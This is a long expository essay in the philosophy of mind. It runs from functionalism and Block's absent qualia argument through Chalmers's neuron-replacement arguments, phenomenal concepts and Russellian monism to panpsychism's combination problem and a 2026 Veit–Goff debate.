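Kripke's work also forced a change in the identity theory. Place and Smart had both said that sensations are identical to brain processes but might not have been. Later identity theorists could accept Kripke's view that true identities are necessary and still hold that we can discover this one only through research.

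### Pain in an octopus

Putnam objected that the identity theory is too ambitious. If pain is one particular physical and chemical state of the brain, then every mammal, reptile, octopus or extraterrestrial that feels pain must be able to enter that state. Putnam granted that this is possible, since octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells. But the theory requires a single physical state for every kind of mental state, so it is false if even hunger has a different physical basis in an octopus and a mammal. An identity theorist could define hunger as "either the mammal's state or the octopus's state", but Putnam thought this too artificial to take seriously.

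He proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and has two internal states:

| Coin inserted | Machine is in state 1 | Machine is in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

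The table defines each state completely by what the machine does with a coin and which state comes next. It doesn't matter whether the machine contains gears or circuits. Functionalists think a far larger table of this kind describes a person, with signals from the sense organs as inputs and signals to the muscles as outputs. In Putnam's version, the transitions can be probabilistic, and an organism that feels pain needs damage sensors and a strong preference against their signals.

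On this view, an octopus and a person could both be in pain, since their different nervous systems could share the relevant organisation. Putnam pointed out that a body with an immaterial soul could also have that organisation. Functionalism therefore doesn't imply physicalism. A functionalist who is also a physicalist adds that physical states in fact play the roles.

### A nation connected by radio

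In his absent qualia argument, Block doubts that the right organisation is enough for experience. He imagines that the government of China persuades a billion people to imitate one person's mind for an hour. Satellites display a symbol for the system's current state, and the participants are connected by radio to an artificial body. Each participant follows one simple rule, such as sending a particular signal and changing the display to "M" when it shows "G" and a certain signal arrives. Together the rules make up the table that describes the person, so the system is functionally equivalent to the person. If functionalism is true, the system feels pain when the person would, but Block finds it doubtful that it feels anything.

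One objection is that the system would be far too slow. Block replies that we might meet aliens whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography, and that their slowness would not show that they had no minds.

Putnam had already tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that no creature capable of pain has parts that themselves have the organisation required for pain. A swarm of bees, for example, would not count as a single sufferer. Block responds with another thought experiment, in which settlers arrive in a region of space where tiny intelligent beings fly spaceships that imitate electrons and protons. The settlers eat food and breathe air made from this matter, and after a few years their bodies consist mostly of it. Their neurons work exactly as before, so it is hard to believe that they have stopped feeling pain.

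A more serious difficulty is that a lump of grey tissue doesn't look capable of feeling pain either. Block accepts this, but says that people know from their own case that brains can have qualia, and don't know this about the system of a billion participants. The artificial body's winces can also be explained well without pain, since someone designed the system to imitate a person who winces. These points justify doubt about the system, but they don't show that it feels nothing.

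Block thinks functionalists face a choice between two errors. If they define pain loosely enough to include very different creatures, they also include systems that probably feel nothing. If they add details of human psychology or neurology to exclude those systems, they risk excluding octopuses and aliens, the same objection Putnam raised against the identity theory.

### Inverted colours and the genetics of cones

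Two people with the same functional organisation could perhaps have different experiences. Ripe tomatoes might look to one the way grass looks to the other. Both would have learned to call tomatoes "red" and would sort coloured objects the same way, so nobody would notice the difference.

Nida-Rümelin argued in *Pseudonormal Vision* (1996) that there is scientific evidence for real cases of qualia inversion. The eye's L and M cones normally contain different pigments, but in some colour-blind people both types contain the same one. According to the genetic theory that explains this, the two pigments could also be switched. A 1974 estimate puts the frequency of switched pigments at about 14 in 10,000 males. These "pseudonormal" people should be able to tell colours apart as well as anyone else, but red objects might cause the activity in their brains that green objects cause in other people's,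 and vice versa. As Ross points out, nobody knows whether anyone has switched pigments.

Even if some people do have switched cone pigments, they see inverted colours only if two further assumptions hold. First, the brain must treat each signal according to the type of cone it comes from. If it instead learns which cones respond to which light, switching the pigments may change nothing beyond the eye. Second, how a colour looks must depend on what happens inside the perceiver. Some functionalists deny this, because they define an experience partly by its normal causes in the world.

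If both assumptions are true, they are a problem for functionalists who define colour experiences by the objects that cause them and the words and actions that follow. But the identity theory predicts the inversion, since the same brain activity would go with the same look. To refute physicalism, a dualist would need physical duplicates who see different colours, and a person with switched pigments differs physically from a person with normal ones.

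### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The strongest argument that functional duplicates have the same experiences comes from Chalmers (1995), a dualist. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, he considers duplicates that match a person in enough detail to share every disposition to behave, which probably means matching the person neuron by neuron. He supposes that such a duplicate, made of silicon chips, has no experience, and tries to show that this leads to an incredible conclusion.

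In one thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips, until only chips are left. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron it replaced did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the final system has no experience, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually during the replacement.

If rich experience disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules within it, could remove all of it. Chalmers thinks this would require a discontinuity in the basic laws of nature unlike any that scientists have found.

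To show what is wrong with gradual fading, Chalmers describes Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe says that the uniforms are bright red and yellow, that the crowd is loud and that his head is throbbing. In fact he sees faded pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. He is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. The philosopher John Searle suggested that someone in this position might know the truth but be unable to say it, and listen in horror as their own voice said that all was well. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could carry such thoughts, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the person was enjoying the game.

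The fading argument doesn't rule out inverted colours, because a person whose colours change gradually need not be wrong about how vivid or varied they are. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument. Suppose a person sees red where their silicon duplicate sees blue, and chips replace the person's neurons in ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue, so at least one stage must change the experience noticeably. Chalmers imagines installing the chips for that stage beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch that puts either set in control. Each flip of the switch would change the colour the person sees, but their functional organisation would stay the same, so they would not react or even judge that anything had happened. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

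He concedes that the argument doesn't exclude very slight differences in shade, or differences that depend on the system's speed or its distant past, though he sees no reason to expect them. He also considers brain-damaged patients who are blind but insist that they can see, and replies that their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

A better objection is that anyone who thinks the silicon duplicate feels nothing already believes that a system can sincerely describe experiences it doesn't have. Joe's reports come from the same organisation, so such a person has little reason to trust them. Chalmers can answer that the duplicate has no experience to be wrong about, while Joe is a conscious, rational being, and such beings usually judge their experiences correctly. But all the evidence for that generalisation comes from creatures with ordinary brains, and it may not hold for someone whose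 neurons have been replaced. Chalmers claims only that his conclusion is plausible, not that he has proved it. The argument does show that anyone who thinks silicon would remove experience has to accept strange consequences.

His conclusion is also narrower than it may seem. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* explains that the conclusion allows that the laws of nature might prevent any material other than living cells from having the right organisation. It also allows functional duplicates to differ in experience under other laws.

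This is why Chalmers can accept the conclusion as a dualist. He thinks that under the actual laws of nature, a population organised like a brain would have experiences, but that one can conceive of the same population having none under other laws. On his view, which he calls nonreductive functionalism, the right organisation always comes with experience, but this may be because of a psychophysical law. If the replacement argument succeeds, it establishes which systems have qualia but leaves open whether qualia are physical.

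### Two concepts of one state

Physicalists therefore still have to explain why qualia seem to be more than brain states. Type-B physicalists trace the epistemic gap to phenomenal concepts, the special concepts people have of their own experiences. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers, 2006) calls this perhaps the most attractive option for a physicalist but argues that it fails.

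Loar treats phenomenal concepts as concepts for recognising things. A hiker may notice an unfamiliar cactus and learn to recognise more of "those" without knowing anything about its biology. A botanist may know the biology of the species without being able to recognise it. They have different concepts of the same plant, and reflection alone would not reveal that the two concepts refer to the same thing. Loar thinks people can likewise recognise an experience as "one of those" and also study it as a brain state. But the hiker recognises the cactus by its appearance, whereas an experience triggers recognition directly.

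The philosopher David Papineau compares phenomenal concepts with quotation marks. A writer can mention a word by putting the word itself between quotation marks. Papineau suggests that a phenomenal concept has the form "that state: ...", with the experience itself, or an imagined version of it, filling the gap. Katalin Balog similarly holds that an instance of pain can be part of the concept someone uses to think about pain.

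Papineau uses this to explain why it feels wrong to identify pain with the activity of certain neurons. When people think about pain in this way, they feel something a little like pain. When they think about neurons, they don't. They conclude that the neurons leave out the pain, but the pain is missing only from their thought about the neurons, and a thought doesn't have to contain the thing it is about.

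Both versions would explain why zombies seem possible. If a thought depends on having an experience, nobody can derive it from a physical description. Someone can therefore describe a brain completely, add that it feels nothing, and find no contradiction, even if the brain state they have described is the feeling. Mary likewise seems to learn a new fact because she can't form the phenomenal concept of red until she has seen red.

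### Chalmers's dilemma

For this strategy to support physicalism, physical facts must explain why people have such concepts, and the concepts must explain what people know about their experiences. Chalmers argues that no theory of phenomenal concepts can do both. Let P be all the physical truths, as before. Let C be the claim that people have concepts with the special features that a theory describes. Let E be the claim that people have the true and justified beliefs about experience that they actually have. In slightly reworded form, the argument runs:

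1. P without E is conceivable.
2. If P without E is conceivable, then either P without C is conceivable or C without E is conceivable.
3. If P without C is conceivable, P does not explain C.
4. If C without E is conceivable, C does not explain E.
5. Therefore either P does not explain C, or C does not explain E.

Chalmers supports the first premise by imagining a zombie version of Mary leaving her room. She becomes able to sort red things together, and she may learn that she is now in "this" state, whatever it is. But she doesn't learn what red looks like, because nothing looks like anything to her. The second premise follows because this zombie either lacks the special concepts, in which case the physical facts don't guarantee them, or has them, in which case they don't guarantee Mary's knowledge. The argument requires only that zombies are conceivable, which type-B physicalists usually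 accept.

Papineau's theory illustrates the dilemma. Suppose an engineer builds a device that represents its own internal state by including that state in the representation. If the engineer replaced that state with another that had the same causes and effects, the device would not know anything different. So the mechanism seems too weak to explain how Mary learns about the quality of her experience. If we say instead that the included state is an experience with a felt quality, the theory might explain what Mary learns, but only by assuming what physicalists need to explain. Chalmers thinks Loar's theory makes this kind of assumption, since Loar does not say how a brain state could present its own nature so directly.

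John Perry and others reply that Mary learns less than she seems to. Someone who knows every objective fact about history may still not know what time it is now. Perhaps Mary similarly learns only that "this" is the state she had read about, which a zombie could learn too. Chalmers answers that only the person in the situation has this kind of ignorance. If Mary doesn't know that it is now noon, an observer who knows all the objective facts isn't missing any fact about her day. But a colour scientist who knows all the objective facts and has never seen red still doesn't know what the tomato looks like to Mary. This is a good reason to think that Mary learns more than which state she is in.

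In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet make the bolder reply that zombies would know as much about themselves as people do. When a zombie says "I am conscious", it is talking about a state of its own, which the paper calls "schmenomenal", rather than experience as people have it, and it is right that it has that state. Similarly, the inhabitants of Twin Earth are right when they say their lakes contain what they call "water". If so, the zombie's beliefs are as true and as justified as ours, and the opening premise is false.

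Chalmers objects by imagining two zombies in a debate. One says that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond any function, and the other denies it. The denier seems to be right, although in our world a type-B physicalist would side with the other speaker. Chalmers adds that people who conceive of a zombie conceive of a being with nothing inside to know about, not one with a substitute for experience. Carruthers and Veillet can reply that whether a zombie's words refer to anything depends on the correct theory of reference, which intuitions about zombies do not settle. Murillo-Lara attacks the same part of the argument on the grounds that zombies lack a kind of mental state that people have. If sharing our epistemic situation requires having all our mental states, zombies don't share it for that reason alone, and they can't be used to test what phenomenal concepts explain.

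Some physicalists reject the demand for explanation in premises 3 and 4. They say scientists often explain one thing by identifying it with another, even if nobody could have deduced the identity. Chalmers answers that this reply, if it worked, would also remove the original explanatory gap, so physicalists would not need phenomenal concepts to explain it.

He thinks it is most reasonable for a type-B physicalist to accept that the physical facts do not explain phenomenal concepts in this demanding sense. The physicalist can say that having such a concept is identical with being in some physical state, just as having a pain is. That position is consistent, but the concepts then no longer provide a separate reason to think that an epistemic gap can exist without an ontological one. The physicalist must get that reason elsewhere, such as from Smart's appeal to simplicity or the causal argument.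 If those arguments are strong enough, phenomenal concepts describe what a purely physical creature's knowledge of itself might be like.

### Ignorance of the physical facts

Other philosophers think the gap exists because people don't know enough about the physical world. Stoljar illustrates this with slugs that live on a mosaic. The tiles are shaped like triangles and pie slices, and some of the slices form circles. The slugs can detect triangles and circles, but not slices. They can't see how triangles could make up a circle, so they may conclude that circles are something extra, when in fact circles consist of the tiles they can't detect.

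People may be in a similar position. When they conceive of a zombie, they may be imagining a being that matches them only in the physical respects they know about. A physical truth that nobody has thought of might rule the zombie out. This reply doesn't require a strange kind of necessity or a special theory of concepts.

If Stoljar is right, the ignorance could be temporary, but Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that it is probably permanent. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains experience, but that human minds cannot grasp it, just as rats cannot grasp things that monkeys understand. People learn about experience by introspection, which does not show them the brain. They learn about the brain through the senses, which show it only as an object in space. McGinn thinks theories built to explain such observations will never need to mention experience.

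Finding the explanation would refute McGinn. Continued failure to find it is weak evidence for his view, because dualists expect the same failure. His argument from the senses is also questionable. Physicists have introduced concepts such as quantum states and curved spacetime, which are very unlike anything people perceive, and it is hard to know the limits of such invention in advance.

Broad's mistake about chemical compounds gives some support to the idea that our ignorance is temporary. But quantum mechanics explained the behaviour of compounds by adding facts about structure and behaviour, and the behaviour of compounds is a fact of the same kind. If Chalmers is right that physical accounts explain only structure and function, and that explaining these is never enough to explain experience, more physics of the same kind will not help.

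Stoljar can deny that every physical truth is about structure and function. The slices in his mosaic would then stand for truths about what matter is like in itself, apart from how it is arranged and what it does. That reply would bring him close to Russellian monism.

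## Panpsychism and what physics leaves unsaid about matter

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physicists discover how matter is arranged and how it behaves, but not what it is like in itself. This puts them in a similar position to Stoljar's slugs, which know nothing about some of the tiles they live on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, the astronomer Arthur Eddington independently expressed very similar thoughts in lectures the same year. Philosophers ignored the idea for much of the twentieth century, but it now underlies the best-known form of panpsychism, the view that experience is a basic and widespread feature of matter.

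### What an electron is like in itself

A physicist would explain an electron's negative charge by saying that the electron repels negatively charged things and attracts positively charged ones. Its mass, likewise, is its tendency to resist acceleration and to attract other things by gravity. Unlike weight, mass depends only on the object itself, but physicists still define it by what the object would do. Even taking up space may be a kind of behaviour. Leibniz pointed out that a body occupies a region by keeping other things out of it.

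Eddington thought physicists could not do better than this, because they can only go on the pointer readings of their instruments. A pointer responds to what an electron does, but doesn't show what else, if anything, the electron is.

People seem to know one piece of matter, their own brain, in a way that doesn't depend on physics. Someone with a sore toe could study their brain with instruments, but they can also feel the pain. If the pain is a state of the brain, they seem to know what that state is like in itself, not only what it does. Eddington called it rather "silly" to assume that the hidden nature of matter is unlike mind and then to wonder where mind comes from.

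Mørch sets out the reasoning in steps. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. The properties that physicists describe are all structural, meaning that they consist in relations and dispositions.
2. Whatever has a structure must also have intrinsic properties, which characterise it apart from its relations to other things.
3. The only intrinsic properties that people know are those of experience.
4. People should not posit unknown properties when known ones would do.
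5. Therefore the intrinsic properties of matter are those of experience.

Mørch illustrates the second step with software, which can't run without hardware. The fourth step appeals to simplicity. Goff, in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, compares physics to a black-and-white drawing that philosophers have to colour in. They already know that brains are coloured in with experience, and he thinks the most sensible option is to colour in the rest the same way.

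This is the weakest part of the argument. Brains are a tiny and unusual sample of matter. Goff can reply that brains contain the same kinds of particle as everything else, but the arrangement of those particles might be what makes brains conscious. An electron's experience also probably wouldn't count as a *known* property. People know what pain and the taste of coffee are like, but an electron's experience would presumably be unlike anything a person has felt. So simplicity gives some reason to take panpsychism seriously, but it doesn't make the view as probable as Goff claims.

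### How a pain could make someone hop

The same idea provides an answer to the causal argument for physicalism. When someone stubs a toe and hops, physicists could in principle trace the hop back through muscles and nerves to particles with mass and charge. Russellian monists say that the pain belongs to the inner nature of the things in this chain and isn't a further cause added to it.

Whether Russellian monism respects causal closure depends on how the principle is read. On a narrow reading, every physical effect has a cause with only physical properties. Russellian monists reject this because they think a cause can't have only structural properties, just as software can't exist without hardware. On a broader reading, every physical effect has a sufficient cause whose structure is entirely physical. Russellian monists accept this, and Mørch argues that it is all the evidence supports.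 Physiologists have found that the causes of movement obey physical laws, but this doesn't settle what the things obeying those laws are. Interactionists can't use this reply, because they believe some causal relations fall under other laws.

The reply gives pain a role, but it may not be the role people want. If another inner nature could have had the same structure as the pain, the person would still have hopped with that nature in its place, so the fact that the pain hurts seems to make no difference to the hopping. Similarly, chess pieces have to be made of something, but the game would go the same way with wood or ivory.

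Mørch makes the bolder claim that pain makes a person try to avoid it because of how it feels, so nothing with a different feel could have the same role. This would also explain why harmful things tend to hurt, which James challenged epiphenomenalists to explain. But her view requires that people can detect a necessary connection between feeling pain and trying to avoid it, and Hume denied that anyone ever experiences such a connection between cause and effect.

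### Five views about what is basic

Philosophers who think that physicists leave something out disagree about what it is. The main options overlap with some older views about mind and matter:

| View | What is basic | Does an electron have experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Panpsychism | Very simple experiences, usually those of particles | Yes |
| Panprotopsychism | Properties that are not experiences but make up experience when combined in the right way | No |
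| Neutral monism | Something neither mental nor physical | No |
| Cosmopsychism | The experience of the universe as a whole | Not necessarily |
| Idealism | Minds or experiences, and nothing else | Depends on the version |

Most panpsychists think that each particle in a rock has some extremely simple experience, but that such experiences form a single mind only in special cases, such as brains. They do not believe that the rock itself has a mind, or that electrons have thoughts or wishes.

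Panprotopsychism avoids attributing experience to particles by saying that experience consists of hidden properties that are not themselves experiences. As Stoljar pointed out, ordinary physicalists also think that experience consists of things that are not experiences. Panprotopsychists therefore add that someone who knew the hidden properties could in principle deduce what it is like to be the person who has them. Brian Cutter's *Against the Middle Ground* describes a difficulty for this addition. One way to motivate the arguments against physicalism is to claim that no truths about non-experiential things entail a truth about experience. If that claim is correct, truths about the hidden properties don't entail one either, so the arguments also count against panprotopsychism.

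Neutral monists, who at various times included James and Russell, try to treat mind and matter equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism* explains that they take both to be groups of more basic elements. A patch of red, for example, might belong to one group that makes up a tomato and another that makes up someone's mind. Neutral monists then have to say what these elements are and how they relate to mind and matter.

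Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is conscious, and that small things exist and are as they are because of the whole, which reverses the usual order of explanation. The universe need not be a god on this view, since its experience could be a mess, with no thoughts or plans.

Idealists hold that everything is fundamentally mental. In George Berkeley's version, physical objects are appearances in the minds of those who perceive them. Other idealists accept everything physicists say about structure but think this structure follows from the nature of experiences. This works well for some relations. Red resembles orange, for instance, just because of what each colour is like. It is much harder to see how the character of two experiences could determine the distance between them or which one causes the other. Many panpsychists therefore treat space or causation as basic in addition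 to experience, so they are not idealists.

### Strawson's argument against emergence

In 2006 the philosopher Galen Strawson argued that experience cannot arise from matter that has none, however complex its organisation. Most people would say that electrons have no experience and that it first appears when matter is organised in a sufficiently complex way.

Strawson accepts that wholes often have properties their parts lack. No water molecule is liquid, for example, but water molecules slide past each other instead of locking together, and anyone who understands how they move can see why a large number of them would flow. The explanation uses the same family of concepts throughout, such as shape, size, mass and motion. Strawson thinks all real emergence is like this. Something about the parts must make the new property appear, even if only God could understand it.

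Strawson finds nothing like this for experience. If the parts of a brain are wholly non-experiential, no single family of concepts seems to cover both them and the feeling of pain. Pain would then arise by a miracle every time a brain developed. He concludes that the parts must already involve experience.

Thomas Nagel had published a more cautious argument in 1979. He assumed that living things consist entirely of ordinary matter, that they really have mental states, that the properties of a complex thing follow intelligibly from those of its parts, and that mental states don't follow from physical properties alone. It follows that matter has non-physical properties from which mental states do follow, and these may or may not be experiences. According to Mørch, Nagel rejected even this conclusion because he found it too implausible, though he couldn't say exactly where the argument went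 wrong.

Strawson's stronger conclusion is harder to defend. Future scientists might discover concepts that cover both experience and its non-experiential ingredients, much as quantum theory introduced concepts that Broad could not have foreseen. Dualists can reply instead that a basic law of nature links brains with experience. Strawson is reluctant to accept laws that could have been otherwise (Goff, Seager and Allen-Hermanson 2022, *Notes to Panpsychism*), but many philosophers accept them. Type-B physicalists can say that the emergence of pain only seems unintelligible, because of the special concepts people use to think about their own pains.

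A related argument starts from the premise that consciousness has no borderline cases. Someone going under anaesthetic may have less and less experience, but it seems that at each moment they have either some or none. Embryos and species, however, develop by tiny steps. If experience was once absent, then moving a few particles must at some point have made the difference between none and some, and it would be strange for so small a change to have that effect. Goff used this argument for panpsychism in 2013. Michael Tye, until then an influential physicalist, adopted a form of panprotopsychism in 2021 on similar grounds. A physicalist can reject the premise that there are no borderline cases, since people have no practice in recognising what one would be like from the inside.

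Strawson's argument also assumes that panpsychists can explain human experience better than physicalists can. Panpsychists start from simple experiences, but they still have to explain how those make up a person's experience.

### Twelve people and a sentence

James raised this difficulty in 1890. He imagined taking a sentence of twelve words and telling one word to each of twelve people. Nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence, however closely they stand together or however hard each thinks of their word. James thought that a hundred feelings packed together would likewise remain separate, each without awareness of the others. If a hundred-and-first feeling appeared that belonged to the whole group, it would be a new fact that nobody could have deduced from the hundred. The philosopher William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995 (Coleman 2012, *Mental Chemistry*).

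Goff points out that James denied that anything combines, not just minds. James said that water is just the same hydrogen and oxygen atoms in new positions. Few people now find this troubling for water, so panpsychists need to know whether minds are different.

Goff once used Lego to argue that subjects don't combine the way bricks do. If someone stacks seven bricks, there has to be a tower, but if seven subjects each see one colour of the spectrum, it doesn't follow that an eighth subject sees white. Goff later decided that this was not quite the right contrast, because a philosopher can say without contradiction that there are stacked bricks but no further thing called a tower. He now thinks the difference lies in how well people understand the two cases. Nobody can tell by reflection alone what plastic is made of, so what people can imagine about bricks is a poor guide to what is possible.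 But when people attend to a pain, he thinks, they know exactly what it is to feel that way. So if they can coherently imagine the seven subjects without an eighth, that situation is possible, and the seven subjects can't by themselves explain the existence of another.

The zombie argument can also be made against this form of panpsychism. One can imagine a physical duplicate of a person in which every particle has an experience but the duplicate as a whole has none. Someone who rejects physicalism because zombies are conceivable seems bound to reject this form of panpsychism for the same reason.

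Chalmers divides the combination problem into three parts, which concern how separate subjects could combine into one, how qualities combine, and how structure arises. The problem about qualities arises because physicists describe only a few basic properties, such as mass and charge, so on most versions of panpsychism there are only a few basic kinds of experience. Yet people experience an enormous variety of colours, smells, sounds and emotions, and it is hard to see how so few basic kinds could produce them all. Patrick Lewtas avoids the problem by positing a basic quality for every basic quality in human experience, but this gives up much of the simplicity that made panpsychism attractive.

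The problem of structure is that experience and the brain seem to be structured differently. A clear sky looks smooth and continuous, while the brain activity that goes with seeing it involves huge numbers of separate particles. Stoljar replies that people may be confusing the structure of the experience with the structure of what it represents. A description of a smooth surface, for example, can consist of separate letters. This may account for the sky's apparent smoothness, but panpsychists who believe that introspection shows them what experience is like in itself can't easily say that introspection misleads them about its structure.

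### Bonds, qualities and shared experiences

Goff answers the problem of subjects by proposing that particles can form a mind if they stand in the right relation to each other, which he calls phenomenal bonding. The argument from the seven colours shows only that the subjects' existence alone doesn't guarantee a further subject, just as engine parts don't guarantee an engine until someone puts them together.

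Nobody has a clear idea of what phenomenal bonding is. Goff's explanation is that physicists describe relations only mathematically and causally, and that introspection shows each person just one subject, so it can't reveal how subjects are related. The bonding relation might still be the inner nature of some relation that physicists study, such as distance. But if it were the inner nature of distance, any things at a distance from each other would form a mind, including a person and a cat, or half a rock and some of the air around it.

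Goff's explanation of people's ignorance is reasonable, but physicalists can offer the same kind of explanation. If panpsychists can appeal to an unknown relation that turns many minds into one, it is hard to see why Stoljar can't appeal to an unknown physical truth that turns unconscious matter into a mind. Goff answers that panpsychism is the more elegant theory, so he again appeals to simplicity.

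Sam Coleman concludes that subjects can't combine. If one person sees only red and another sees only blue, each point of view consists partly in what it leaves out. A mind that combined both would have to see only red and also only blue, which is a contradiction.

Coleman therefore denies that particles are subjects, so he doesn't have to explain how small points of view combine. On his view, called panqualityism, matter has qualities like those in experience, but nobody experiences them until they play the right role in a creature's thinking. A brain makes someone aware of red in roughly the way functionalists describe, but the redness itself was already in the matter.

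The quality of a pain that nobody feels is hard to conceive of, which is one objection to panqualityism. A more damaging objection is that the arguments against functionalism also apply to Coleman's account of awareness. It seems possible to imagine a creature whose brain contains all the right qualities in the right roles but who is not aware of any of them. Anyone who rejects physicalism because of zombies has a similar reason to reject panqualityism. The view is more promising for someone who thinks that functionalists can explain awareness but not qualities.

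Luke Roelofs accepts that small parts of matter are subjects of experience, but denies that an experience can belong to only one subject. In *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, on The Brains Blog, Roelofs proposes that whenever a part of something has an experience, the whole has that same experience. A person has the experiences of their neurons, just as they have the mass of their neurons. James's twelve people would then form a group that experiences all twelve words. The group would still not understand the sentence, because its parts lack the connections that let a brain compare words and respond to them.

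By the same rule, tables, the solar system and the air in a room are conscious. Roelofs accepts this, and argues that any line between conscious and unconscious arrangements of matter would be arbitrary. The view also adds less experience than it seems to, since a table has no experiences besides those of its parts. Roelofs suggests that most things lack the complex kind of consciousness that goes with attention and memory, and that this is the kind people have in mind when they ask whether fish are conscious.

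Roelofs also tries to explain where the variety of qualities comes from. Someone who sees a red patch beside a yellow one can tell the two apart. Roelofs cautiously suggests that seeing orange may involve experiencing red and yellow together without being able to tell them apart. Even qualities that seem simple, such as red or the taste of mint, might be blends of qualities that parts of the brain experience. A commenter on the blog objected that two smells may blend in the air or the nose to cause one new experience, which isn't the same as two experiences blending. Roelofs accepts the distinction but sees no reason why experiences could not blend as well.

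Roelofs's theory is the most fully developed way of combining small minds, and it directly rejects Coleman's assumption that a subject must have its own experiences *and no others*. But sharing experiences doesn't by itself unify them. The group of twelve and a person who reads the sentence both have every word in their experience. Roelofs explains the difference in unity by the connections in the reader's brain. To many people it seems that the reader is also aware of the words together in a way that goes beyond having the right connections. If so, the theory leaves out part of what it set out to explain.

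### Starting from the universe, or making new minds

Cosmopsychists take the universe to be the basic mind, so they face James's example in reverse. They have to explain how someone within that mind can think of one word and know nothing of the other eleven. Goff has argued that it is easier to understand how a large mind could include smaller ones than how small minds could add up to a large one. Others think it is just as hard. Coleman's contradiction also seems to arise here, because the universe's point of view includes everything a person's leaves out. Mørch notes another objection, that the physical universe doesn't seem to have the kind of unified structure a unified mind would need.

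In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, Goff proposes that new subjects are a real addition to the world, but that the qualities they experience derive from more basic qualities. This compromise avoids the contradiction by giving up on building subjects out of anything.

Emergent panpsychists give up that attempt for experience in general. They say that the experiences of particles *cause* a person's experience, as fire causes smoke, rather than compose it. James's hundred-and-first feeling is then what one should expect. The difficulty is that the person's experience may have no causal role. If the experiences of the particles already underlie everything physical in the brain, the person's pain either has no physical effects or causes movements that already have a sufficient cause. Russellian monism was meant to avoid these problems. Goff, Seager and Allen-Hermanson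 add that if emergent panpsychists can appeal to a basic law by which simple experiences produce human experience, others can appeal to a basic law by which matter with no experience produces it.

Seager and Mørch have each suggested that the small experiences fuse, like drops of water running together. The small experiences then no longer exist separately, so the large one can take over their role. But particles in the brain do not seem to disappear into a larger whole. Mørch looks for a sign of fusion in integrated information theory, according to which only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious.

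In *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025), the physicist Rodolfo Gambini proposes that two simple subjects fuse into one when they become quantum-entangled. He points out that an entangled pair of particles can have a definite spin in some direction although neither particle does. A full description of *n* entangled particles needs 2*ⁿ* numbers, so ten particles need 1,024, and most of this information is about the whole rather than the parts.

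An entangled whole has properties that its parts do not determine, so entanglement fits the idea of fusion better than drops of water do. Gambini says his view would become very plausible if researchers found robust entangled states linked to the firing of neurons. They have not, and the usual doubts about whether such states could last in a brain apply here. Ordinary collisions also entangle particles with their surroundings, so Gambini would need to explain why the merged subject stops at the edge of the brain, or of some part of it.

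### Whether structure needs anything beneath it

All of these proposals would be unnecessary if matter had no hidden nature. Ontic structural realists hold that the physical world consists only of structure. Dispositional essentialists similarly hold that a description of everything an electron would do fully describes what it is.

The usual reply is that this leads to a regress. Flammable things are disposed to burn, so to understand flammability we have to know what burning is. If burning is just another disposition, we have to know what it leads to, and so on without end. Russell joked that if everything were like this, all the things in the world would be "each other's washing".

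The regress is less serious if people can understand a whole network of dispositions at once. Mathematicians know what the number 2 is entirely from its relations to other numbers, and they don't seem to be missing its inner nature. But if the physical world is also pure structure, it is unclear how it differs from an abstract mathematical object with the same structure. The physicist Max Tegmark accepts that there is no difference and that every mathematically possible universe exists. Most others who think the physical world is pure structure say that physical relations differ from mathematical ones because they are causal.

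Mørch replies that such causal power would itself be mysterious. She adds that people experience causal power, if at all, when they act or try to do something, so power as they know it is mental. This argument assumes that one should prefer known properties to unknown ones. Structural realists can answer that scientists routinely use causation in their explanations but have never needed to appeal to the experiences of electrons.

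Panpsychists could make the weaker claim that matter might have a hidden nature even if structure doesn't require one. But then experience would not be needed for physical causes to work, so it would lose the causal role that made Russellian monism attractive.

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different worry about basing physics on experience. Experience seems to take time, but in several theories of quantum gravity neither space nor time is fundamental. If one of those theories is right, it is hard to see how experience could exist at the most basic level.

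### What introspection reveals

In January 2026 the philosopher Walter Veit attacked panpsychism in *Is consciousness everywhere?*, calling it a beautiful and romantic idea but saying that this doesn't make it true. He also wrote that panpsychists want to revolutionise or abandon physics, which is inaccurate for most of them. According to Roelofs, almost all contemporary panpsychists defer completely to physics and chemistry about what causes what, and add only a claim about what accompanies those causes.

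The following month Veit published an essay replying to Goff. Goff responded in the comments, and the two argued for five days. Veit writes in *My Debate With Philip Goff* (2026) that no real winner emerged.

Goff began by denying two claims he thought Veit had attributed to him: that introspection is infallible, and that people know from their own case what experience is like for every creature. His argument requires only a variant of the Mary case, in which a neuroscientist blind from birth will never know what it is like to see red.

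Veit answered that a blind neuroscientist could learn something about seeing colours by studying the physical processes. He said that Donald Griffin and other scientists who study bats understand what it is like to be a bat much better than most people do. Goff agreed that the neuroscientist could learn a lot about the *structure* of colour experience, such as how it varies in quantity, but asked whether she would know the quality of red. Veit's example doesn't answer that question, but it does show that knowing what an experience is like can come in degrees, and that science can supply some of it.

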